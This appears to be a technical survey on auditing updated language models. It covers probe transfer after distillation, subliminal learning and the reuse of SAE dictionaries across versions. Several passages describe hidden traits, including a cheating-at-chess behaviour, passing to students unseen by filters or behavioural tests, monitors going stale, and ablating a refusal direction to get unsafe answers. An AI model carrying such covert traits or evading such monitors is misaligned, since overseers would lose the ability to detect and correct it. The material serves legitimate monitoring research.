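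The auditor should also check whether the old harmful mechanism is still easy to reactivate. Prompts that resemble the harmful training data are a good place to start, but they require many samples. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned, 100 answers will include no misaligned ones about two-thirds of the time. Measuring the relevant latent on the same prompts may reveal a difference that doesn't show in the answers.

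An auditor who steers the patched version towards the harmful behaviour needs to compare it with the version from before the damage, because even the original GPT-4o became misaligned under enough steering. If the patched version becomes misaligned with half as much steering, some of the damage probably remains. The auditor can also train copies of both versions on a small harmful dataset and count the steps until each becomes misaligned. If the patched version takes 10 steps and the original takes 100, the patched version has not returned to its earlier state, however well it does on the standard questions.

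## Distilled models: probes that survive and traits passed on unseen

Developers also update models by *distillation*, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). They use the word for two kinds of update, so an auditor first has to decide which earlier model to compare the student with.

A company that wants a cheaper copy of a model (the teacher) can train a smaller model (the student) on the teacher's answers, or on the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next tokens. The student then replaces the teacher as the version people use. But the student's weights come from a different starting model, and if its activations have a different length, the teacher's probes won't run on it.

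DeepSeek's small reasoning models are existing base models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from a much larger model, R1. For an audit, the old version is the base model, and R1 supplied only the training text. Each small model keeps its base model's architecture, so an auditor can run the base model's probes on it unchanged.

### One probe on eight successors

Tsatsos tested whether a linear probe trained on a base model still works on that model's successors. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a probe to recognise harmful requests, then applied it at the same layer to two successors: a DeepSeek distillation and the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model.

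The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. The probe used the average activation over the last eight tokens of a prompt, and Tsatsos always tested it on prompt types missing from its training data. The study also measured how far each update rotated the *safety direction*, which is the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones.

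| Base model | AUC on the base model | Rotation, distilled | AUC change, distilled | Rotation, instruction-tuned | AUC change, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

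The changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053 on 1,319 harmless and 655 toxic prompts from an independent benchmark, OR-Bench. Retraining the probes would have helped little, since new probes trained on the successors beat the old ones by only 0.006 to 0.033 on XSTest.

The individual XSTest figures are uncertain. For the distilled maths model, the data are compatible with a loss of 0.045 or somewhat more. The agreement across four families and two test sets is better evidence, though the base models were all Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek used one recipe for all four distillations.

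The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. The rotation was also not specific to safety, since distillation rotated 38 control directions by comparable amounts. Tsatsos built these controls from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the activations. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos examined one checkpoint per family that other researchers had trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. Activations on the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning rotates the main directions of the weight matrices less than supervised fine-tuning does. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because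 they differed too little from the base model to test whether a probe survives change.

### Why a 30° rotation costs so little

In the simplest case, a model's activations on safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal width. Let d be the distance between their centres divided by their standard deviation. The AUC of a probe that points from one centre to the other is then

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

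where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 2, the AUC is 0.92. If an update turns the line between the centres by 30° and the probe keeps its old direction, the probe registers only 2 × cos 30° = 1.73 of the distance. It loses 13% of the separation, but its AUC only falls to 0.89.

Rotation alone should therefore leave about 87% of the separation at 30°, and 82% to 86% at the angles measured for the distilled models. To find the actual share, Tsatsos converted each AUC back into d and divided the old probe's value by that of a probe trained on the successor. The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, which is 6 to 16 percentage points more than rotation alone would leave.

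A likely reason is that real activations spread more widely in some directions than in others. A probe's output changes only when activations move along its weight vector, and part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect it. Suppose the class centres stay 2 apart along the probe's direction but also move 1.15 apart along a second direction, where both kinds of prompt vary five times as widely. The line between the centres has turned by 30°, but the second direction barely helps to tell the classes apart. The best new probe would reach a separation of 2.01, so the old probe keeps over 99% of the achievable separation.

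This explanation is tentative because it rests on four averages. For the instruction-tuned models, the share was above the prediction in two families and below it in the other two.

### The same AUC with more false alarms

AUC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, while a probe in use flags any request that scores above a threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but the probe flags more requests.

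At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. When Tsatsos ran the same probes on the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%. An auditor who looked only at the AUC would have missed this increase.

Ordinary instructions caused few false alarms (0% to 3% on the base models), which suggests that the probes partly detect alarming language. A classifier that used only the text of the prompt had an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes' 0.88 to 0.93. On OR-Bench, the classifier had an AUC of 0.64 and the probes had 0.67 to 0.84, but the gap for Llama was too small to be sure of. Some of what survived distillation was therefore a representation of how dangerous a request sounds.

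### Probes that go out of date

Other probes may be less durable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of probe on two chat models and retested them after 12 updates. Storing the weights at lower precision lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%. Across all the updates, drops of this size occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal data, 36% for a general harmfulness probe, and 8% for a probe trained on XSTest.

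Tsatsos may thus have tested an unusually stable kind of probe. Tsatsos also used the layers where the base model's safety direction worked best, while Duan tested six fixed layers, including some where probes may be more fragile. None of Duan's updates was a distillation from a stronger model, so it remains open whether a personal-data probe would survive one.

Realigning the new activations with the old ones recovered most of the lost accuracy without new labels. In a separate test, Duan used this method to repair all 111 cases that needed it, though a probe counted as repaired once it regained half its lost AUC or its AUC exceeded 0.70.

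### Traits carried by numbers

An old probe looks for something the auditor already knows about, but a student can also learn traits that nobody thought to check. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a trait from training data that appear to have nothing to do with it. Their best-known experiment works as follows:

1. Tell a model in its system prompt that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
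2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
4. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student develops a preference for owls, while a control student trained on numbers from the ordinary model does not. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, using cats instead of owls. The original model named cats in 3.1% of its answers, the control student in 2.9%, and the student of the cat-preferring teacher in 91.1%.

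Subliminal learning also varies across models and traits. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. Even in Qwen, students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did.

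### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud's team found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and explained this with an argument about shared starting weights. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. On an unrelated prompt, the two models' outputs now differ by about JΔ_T, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. One training step to reduce this difference moves the student's weights by

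Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T,

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖²,

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any prompt therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways.

For example, suppose training the teacher to prefer owls changed two weights by (2, 1), and the number lists depend only on the first weight, so J = (1, 0). With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.2, 0), and the overlap is 0.4. If the first weight also affects which animal the model prefers, the student's preference shifts towards owls even though it was trained only to copy numbers.

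If the two models started from different weights, most of the difference between them comes from those starting weights, so training one to match the other's outputs has no particular tendency to teach it the trait.

Li and colleagues tested the argument on small networks. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student saw only images of random noise and learned to copy extra teacher outputs that had played no part in the teacher's training. It classified 75% of real digits correctly when it had the same starting weights as the teacher, but only 9.5%, about the same as guessing, when it had different ones. The proof covers a single training step, while real training takes many. Li and colleagues extend it by assuming that other influences average out, and their measurements showed a noisy but persistent movement in the right direction.

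In language models, a single direction in the activations may account for much of the effect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average shifts in activations that the trait instruction causes in the teacher and fine-tuning causes in the student. The two shifts became closely aligned during training. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Steering also predicted which traits would transfer. It never made the original Qwen model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn those preferences.

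### How far the effect extends

Shared starting weights help a great deal in passing traits to a student, but they aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models that differ only in starting weights or the order of their training data. The table gives the share of students whose probability of naming the target animal exceeded that of every control, and the typical gain among those students.

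| Teacher and student (Pythia, 160 million parameters) | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The strongest transfers between different models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Transfer was more consistent when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, with preferences passing between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Developers increasingly use this form of distillation, so the requirement for shared weights offers less protection than the original experiments suggested.

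Students can acquire behaviors as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

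Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible but don't estimate how common it is in commercial training. The main experiments in both cases used the teacher's token probabilities, and the one on French also restricted fine-tuning to the attention layers, which is unusual in practice. A student built on a different base model learned nothing from a teacher that was good at counting letters.

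The effect also depends on the fine-tuning method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it peaks at a certain size of LoRA add-on, which differs between animals, and disappears when training adjusts all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found it after full fine-tuning of a small Pythia model, so full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee safety.

### What filters and expected tests miss

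The number lists contain no mentions of owls for a filter to remove. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and its AUC was only 0.53. A developer who inspected those lists would probably find nothing to remove.

Scrambling the data may reduce the transfer of traits in some models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, matching only how often the teacher used each one, and still got 40% to 92% of the usual transfer in small Pythia models. In OLMo models, they got 5% to 36%.

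Filtering the text is even less effective if the student learns from token probabilities. The teacher can give "bear" an unusually high probability where the text has a different word, and the student learns from this even though "bear" never appears. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, the transfer fell sharply but did not vanish when teacher and student came from the same model.

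Behavioural tests have a different weakness, because somebody has to choose the questions. An auditor who is worried about weapons or fraud has no reason to ask about owls, or to check whether a name in the prompt changes the language of the reply. Even the right question can miss a trait if the test uses a different system prompt from the one used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. Under that system prompt, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers. With no system prompt the figure was 13.0%, close to the original 8.9%, and with Qwen's default prompt it was 0.9%.

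### What a working probe leaves open

A harmfulness probe could pass the test in Tsatsos's study even if the student had also acquired a trait of this kind, because changes perpendicular to the probe's weight vector don't affect its output. Passing shows that the update preserved one known concept well enough for the probe to detect it, but doesn't show what else the student learned.

An auditor can start looking for the rest in the average difference between the student's activations and its starting model's. Blank and colleagues found the trait in this average, and the Activation Difference Lens turns the same kind of average into readable words. *Delta-Crosscoder* also recovered latents related to cats and numbers from a subliminally trained model. The test prompts should include the chat template and system prompt used in training, since the trait may be inactive without them.

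A single average may not capture more complex traits. Dubiński and colleagues optimised one steering vector to reproduce a student's improved letter counting. The vector raised accuracy from 27% to 49%, compared with 60% for the best student. It failed completely on counts higher than those in its training data, while the student still got 11% of them right.

If the auditor compares the student only with the teacher it replaces, an inherited trait won't show up as a change, because both models have it. Comparing the student with its starting model can show that the trait is new to the student's weights. The developer can narrow down the cause by training a control student on the same prompts, with answers from a model that lacks the suspected trait. A difference that appears in the real student but not in the control probably came from the teacher.

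## Reusing one feature dictionary after an update: when it fails

A linear probe detects one concept, while a feature dictionary can cover tens of thousands. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, and somebody then has to work out what its latents represent. An auditor would therefore prefer to reuse the old version's dictionary, unchanged, on the new version's activations.

With a frozen dictionary, each latent also keeps its number, direction, label and alarm threshold, so an auditor can directly compare how often it is active in each version. For example, latent 500 might be active on 2% of medical questions in the old version and 6% in the new one. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind, which trains a small SAE with 256 latents on a base model, then uses it to encode each fine-tuning checkpoint's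 average activation on 115 neutral prompts. Another model uses the changes in the strengths of the 256 latents to predict how misaligned the checkpoint is.

Comparing two versions of a model with the same feature dictionary is misleading if its latents no longer measure the same things. Even if they still do, an alarm threshold set on the old version may be wrong for the new one. When Tsatsos reused probes on a new version, they ranked prompts about as well as before but raised more false alarms.

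### Four tests of a carried-over dictionary

An auditor can test an old dictionary on a new version in four ways:

1. *Reconstruction error.* The fraction of variance unexplained is Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖², where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average one. It is 0 for a perfect dictionary and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than always guessing the average.
2. *Loss recovered.* The auditor replaces a layer's activations with the rebuilt ones while the model runs, then measures how badly the model predicts text. The score is (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_clean), where L_clean is the normal prediction loss and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activations.
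3. *Unchanged meaning.* Each latent should respond to the same kind of text in both versions. The auditor can correlate its strengths on the same text and read the examples that activate it most in the new version.
4. *Unchanged causal effect.* Steering or ablating a latent should change the new version's answers in the same way as the old version's.

The first two tests take little compute, but a dictionary can pass both even if its labels are wrong. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents French and (0, 1) represents German, and an update swaps them. The old dictionary still rebuilds every activation perfectly, but it now labels French text as German. A real update is unlikely to swap two concepts completely, but it could partly change what some directions represent.

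### Base-model dictionaries on chat models

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied the first two tests to chat-tuning. For each of three model pairs, they trained one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, both at a middle layer on general text. The table shows how well each SAE worked on the chat model.

| Chat model | Dictionary | Loss recovered | Variance explained | Latents active per token |
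|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base model's | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Mistral-7B | Its own | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model's | 97.64% | 59.2% | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Its own | 95.75% | 76.1% | 27 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base model's | 25.32% | −1,499% | 219 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Its own | 99.40% | 79.1% | 60 |

The two Mistral dictionaries score almost equally on loss recovered, but the old one explains noticeably less of the variance. Loss recovered uses a layer replaced with zeros as its baseline. That replacement raises Mistral's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so any dictionary that leaves the model roughly working gets a high score. On replies the chat model had written itself, the old dictionary tripled the loss, from 0.16 to 0.49, and still scored 97.4%. The chat model's own dictionary did only slightly better there, with a loss of 0.46. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge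 that the zero baseline is very unrealistic.

On Gemma v1 2B, the old dictionary's squared error was about 16 times the variance of the activations. The researchers think the error was this large because the weights of the base and chat versions differ far more than in other pairs. This is plausible, but it rests on one pair, and they did not test how large the weight difference can be before a dictionary stops working.

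*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that fine-tuning can cause a similar collapse in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After standard fine-tuning, the old dictionary did worse than a vector of zeros, and about 80% of its features no longer matched. A penalty that kept the new activations close to the old ones reduced the drift, but the overlap in features was still only 0.67.

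The Mistral figures also exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations, most of which are the marker that opens each text or the first line break. When Kissane and colleagues included them, the old dictionary explained only 32.2% of the variance, down from 60.9%, while the chat model's own dictionary still explained about 69%. An auditor should be careful about dropping such tokens, since much of what chat-tuning changes can appear on the markers in a chat template.

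The researchers repaired the old Mistral dictionary by training it on another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new one. With the extreme tokens included, it then explained 65.4% of the variance and used about half as many latents per token as before. They did not check whether the repaired latents were still as useful for interpretation. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* found that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee this.

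### Feature drift

A dictionary may also do worse on a chat model simply because the auditor tests it on chats. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the effect of the update. They trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three layers each, and tested them in three settings.

Switching from web text to chats, with the base model unchanged, raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3 points, for a total of 7 to 8. So roughly two-thirds of the increase came from the change in text, not the update. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little in any setting, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's original training data.

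The researchers then ran both versions of each model on the same web text and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They computed two ratios for these tokens:

explained ratio = ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² / ‖h_chat − h_base‖²

intersection ratio = latents active in both versions / latents active in either version.

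The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the old dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio, which is the number of latents active in both versions divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. This dictionary activates 100 latents for each token, so that range corresponds to about 18 to 67 shared latents.

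Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift*. They think fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate, and rarely creates new ones. The two ratios only partly support this view. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the newly active latents have kept their old meanings, as the French and German example illustrates. The study also doesn't estimate how many latents would change if the activations moved equally far for some unimportant reason.

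A frozen dictionary also biases an audit toward concluding that nothing new has appeared, as in the search for persona latents in GPT-4o. A concept that the update created can only show up as reconstruction error or as an odd combination of old latents. On chats, dictionaries trained on the chat models explained about 9 points more of those models' variance than the old dictionaries did. Some of that gap comes from training on chats, but some could also come from new features.

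### A causal test on refusal

The researchers' experiment on refusal is stronger evidence, because it tests what the old latents do in the new version. They used Gemma 2 2B and its chat version:

1. They recorded activations just before the reply to harmful and harmless instructions, and encoded both models' activations with the base model's dictionary.
2. For each model, they listed the 64 latents whose strength rose most on harmful instructions.
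3. They computed the chat model's refusal direction and approximated it with a weighted sum of the directions in each list.
4. They removed each approximation from the chat model's activations on 100 harmful prompts, and added it on 100 harmless ones.

| Latents chosen from | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | Safe answers to harmful prompts after removal | Refusals of harmless prompts after addition |
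|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| The base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Directions from the old dictionary can therefore control refusal in the new version, which suggests that chat-tuning built refusal at least partly from representations the base model already had. But only 5 of the base model's 64 latents were also on the new version's list. An auditor who had labelled the base model's 64 as signs of a harmful request would mostly be watching the wrong latents after the update.

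Some of that mismatch may come from the prompts. The chat model received its usual template and the base model received plain text, so the researchers recorded activations at different tokens. No single latent represented refusal. The best one from the chat model's list had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction. The researchers also chose the weights in the sum to fit a direction they already knew. The experiment supports reusing old directions in combination, but not reusing an old label for one latent.

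### Pruned models

Pruning reduces the compute needed to run a model by setting some of its weights to zero. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half the weights in the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied each weight's size by the typical size of its input, removed the weights with the smallest results, and did not train the models further. They then compared the original dictionaries with new ones trained on the pruned models. The table gives the variance explained at layer 12 of Gemma.

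| Activations | Old dictionary | New dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Attention output | 80.2% | 85.9% |
| MLP output | 63.1% | 75.0% |

An auditor would gain very little from a new dictionary for the residual stream. The MLP comparison is less reliable. The model's own prediction loss was 5.06 in one evaluation and 3.13 in the other, so the conditions probably differed.

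A new dictionary can also reconstruct activations better without giving the auditor more useful latents. One test measures whether editing latents can change one attribute, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. On MLP output, the old dictionary scored higher than the new one for all six attributes tested, including 0.545 to 0.195 for a city's country. On the residual stream, each dictionary scored higher for three attributes.

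Gupte and colleagues suggest pruning the old dictionary too. With a quarter of its weights removed, it explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream, and with half removed, 82.8%. All these figures come from pruned models, so they show how much retraining would improve the variance explained, but not how much pruning reduced it. The researchers also didn't test whether individual latents respond to the same text as before.

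### Small movements and large changes in latents

Chopra's four fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B seem to show a much more serious problem. The starting model was already instruction-tuned for chat, and Google had published dictionaries for it. Each cell gives the cosine similarity between the old and new models' raw activations, then the cosine similarity between their latent strengths in the largest dictionary (262,144 latents).

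| Training task | Examples | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference (MultiNLI) | 2,000 | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 2,000 | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusal (WildJailbreak) | 2,000 | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

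Much of the change happened early. After 400 language-inference examples, the similarity of the latents at layer 22 had already fallen to 0.740.

Chopra takes these falls as real changes in meaning, but the dictionary's thresholds could produce a similar pattern by themselves. In these SAEs, each latent first computes a score p_i from the activation, and its strength is

z_i = p_i if p_i reaches the threshold τ_i, and 0 otherwise.

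Suppose one latent reads the first coordinate of an activation and another reads the second, and each outputs its coordinate if it exceeds 2.95 and 0 otherwise. An update moves the activation from (3.0, 2.9) to (2.9, 3.0). The raw activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but the latent strengths go from (3, 0) to (0, 3), so their cosine similarity is 0. In a less extreme case, 100 equally strong latents are active and an update replaces 44 of them with others of the same strength, which gives a similarity of 0.56, a figure like Chopra's.

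To interpret that figure, an auditor needs to know how much the latents would change after any movement of the same size. Chopra's study has no such control. It does move the old activations artificially and count which latents switch on or off, but only along the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved them. A control could work as follows:

1. For each token, compute the change δ = h_new − h_old.
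2. Add to h_old a random vector of the same length as δ.
3. Repeat with the δ from a different token, scaled to the same length.
4. Encode the results and compare their latent similarity with the real one.

The third step matters because a random direction in a space of 1,152 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most latents, so it may disturb them little. A change borrowed from another token has a more typical direction. If the borrowed changes also lower the similarity to about 0.56, the auditor can learn little from the drop about which concepts fine-tuning altered on a particular text. If they leave it near 0.9, the update probably changed specific latents, and the auditor should check which ones.

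### Did safety training change earlier layers?

Chopra also reports that refusal training is unusual in affecting early layers most. This is based on the number of latents that switched on or off, which was 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. For the other tasks, at least as many switched at layer 22 as at layer 7.

These counts reflect how many directions the method flagged, not how much each layer changed. The method flags directions that switch unusually many latents compared with other directions in the same layer, then lists the ten most affected latents for each flagged direction. Refusal training had three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so its counts were 30 and 10. But the similarities in the table show that refusal training changed the latents much more at layer 22 than at layer 7, where it changed them slightly less than language-inference or maths training did.

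The claim that fine-tuning disrupts unrelated features needs the same caution. Four of the ten latents listed at layer 22 for language inference concerned code, but code latents might be close to their thresholds. For tool calling at the same layer, the share of listed latents that appeared unrelated to the task also depended on the dictionary, at 42.5% with the smallest and 12% with the largest.

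### When two dictionaries disagree about one model

An auditor whose old dictionary no longer works can train a new one and look for latents that match the old ones. But Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that separately trained dictionaries often contain different latents even when the model hasn't changed. Crosscoders avoid the matching step, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that training them with an L1 penalty can create false differences between models.

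The remedy is a same-model baseline. The auditor trains two dictionaries on the old version from different random starting points and a third on the new version with the same settings, then uses the same method to match old with old and old with new. Suppose 60% of latents match between the two old dictionaries and 55% match between an old one and the new one. Out of 10,000 latents, 4,500 have no match in the new version, but about 4,000 would have had none even without the update. The baseline doesn't show which of the 4,500 are the 500 or so that the update accounts for. Training several dictionaries per version would help, because the better candidates are latents that appear in every dictionary trained on one version and in none trained on the other.

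The usual way to match latents is to compare their directions, but latents with similar directions can be active on different text. Direction is also an incomplete guide to what a latent does. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a latent from the residual stream and one from the next MLP together affect a latent after that MLP, and tested each case by ablating the MLP latent.

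In 88% of the 38,125 strong effects found in a small Pythia model, neither of the first two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the latent they affected. In a preliminary test on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 54%. Strong effects were still more common when similarity was high. In Pythia, they occurred in 70% of the cases where the MLP latent's similarity reached 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all cases.

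Droste and colleagues compared layers of one model rather than successive versions, and one latent can affect another without representing the same concept. Their percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how many matches an auditor would miss after an update. They still show why the auditor should also compare when two matched latents are active and what happens when each is ablated.

### Random dictionaries as a check on the tests

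A high score on standard tests doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true in language models. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

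Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a particular problem for auditors, since a dangerous behaviour may depend on a rarely active feature. A frozen dictionary could reconstruct the new version's activations well and still have no latent for that feature in either version.

On real activations, the researchers trained SAEs while keeping either the latents' directions or the patterns that activate them at or near random values. These baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on several tests:

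| Test | Random baseline | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Some latents may still be useful despite these results, because a latent can detect something reliably even if its direction started out random. But if a carried-over dictionary scores 0.70 for detecting concepts in a new version, the auditor should score a random baseline on the same version before treating 0.70 as evidence that the old features survived.

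### Failure modes and checks

| What goes wrong | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The new activations are outside the range the dictionary can rebuild | Unexplained variance rises sharply, sometimes above 1 | Train a copy briefly on the new version and see how much the error falls |
| The test text changed along with the model | The dictionary also does worse on the old version | Run the old version on the new text first |
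| A few extreme tokens dominate the error | The average error jumps but the median barely moves | Identify these tokens and report them separately |
| Loss recovered hides damage | The score is near 99% but prediction is clearly worse | Report the added loss next to that of a dictionary made for the new version |
| The update shifts all activations by the same amount | The same latents switch on or off on nearly all text | Subtract the average change and encode the activations again |
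| Thresholds exaggerate small movements | Many latents switch while raw activations hardly move | Compare the scores before the threshold, and add movements of equal size from other tokens |
| A latent's label is out of date | Reconstruction is good but the strongest examples concern another subject | Read new examples without seeing the old label, then steer both versions |
| The update created a concept the dictionary lacks | The error is concentrated on one kind of text | Train a small SAE on the part the old dictionary fails to rebuild |
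| Repair changed what the latents mean | Reconstruction recovers but single latents detect their concepts less well | Repeat the tests of meaning and causal effect after the repair |
| Separately trained dictionaries disagree | Many latents have no match in the new version | Match two dictionaries made for the old version |
| The tests are too easy | A dictionary with random directions scores almost as well | Report that baseline next to every score |

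## A successor with a different architecture: dedicated features for each model

An old dictionary will run on a fine-tuned version, though it may mislead the auditor, but it may not run at all on a version with a new architecture. An activation at one layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 numbers, while one in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has 4,096, so a probe made for either model has the wrong number of weights for the other. The problem remains even when the widths match. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both use 4,096 numbers, but their developers trained them separately, so coordinate 17 in one doesn't correspond to coordinate 17 in the other.

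When the successor has a different architecture, the auditor can't subtract one model's activations or weights from the other's, which rules out the Activation Difference Lens, difference-SAEs and stage-wise diffing. The two models may also split the same text into different tokens, and a given layer in the old model has no obvious counterpart in the new one.

### Model stitching

The simplest way to reconnect the models is *model stitching*, which fits a linear map plus a constant from one model's activations to the other's:

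h_new ≈ M h_old + b.

The fit uses ordinary, unlabelled text. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between small and large models from the same family. They fitted both directions at once and penalised the maps if an activation changed when it was mapped to the other model and back. For a chosen layer of the small model, they used the large model's layer whose activations correlated best with it.

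The researchers tested a map by running a text partway through one model, translating the activations and finishing in the other model. The hybrid of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, starting in the small model, had a prediction loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The hybrid that started in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and finished in the 9-billion-parameter version had a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

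| What the researchers transferred | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | About as accurate, on average over eight tasks, as probes trained on the larger model |
| Directions that change the language of a reply | Worked for some languages and failed for others, with more common languages doing better |
| Directions for following format instructions | Weaker than for languages |
| Latents for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list | Mostly kept their effect on the next token |
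| Latents for subject matter, such as food | Some transferred well and others hardly at all |
| A whole SAE | Worse than a new one, but a good starting point that cut the computing needed to train a new one by 30–50% at high accuracy |

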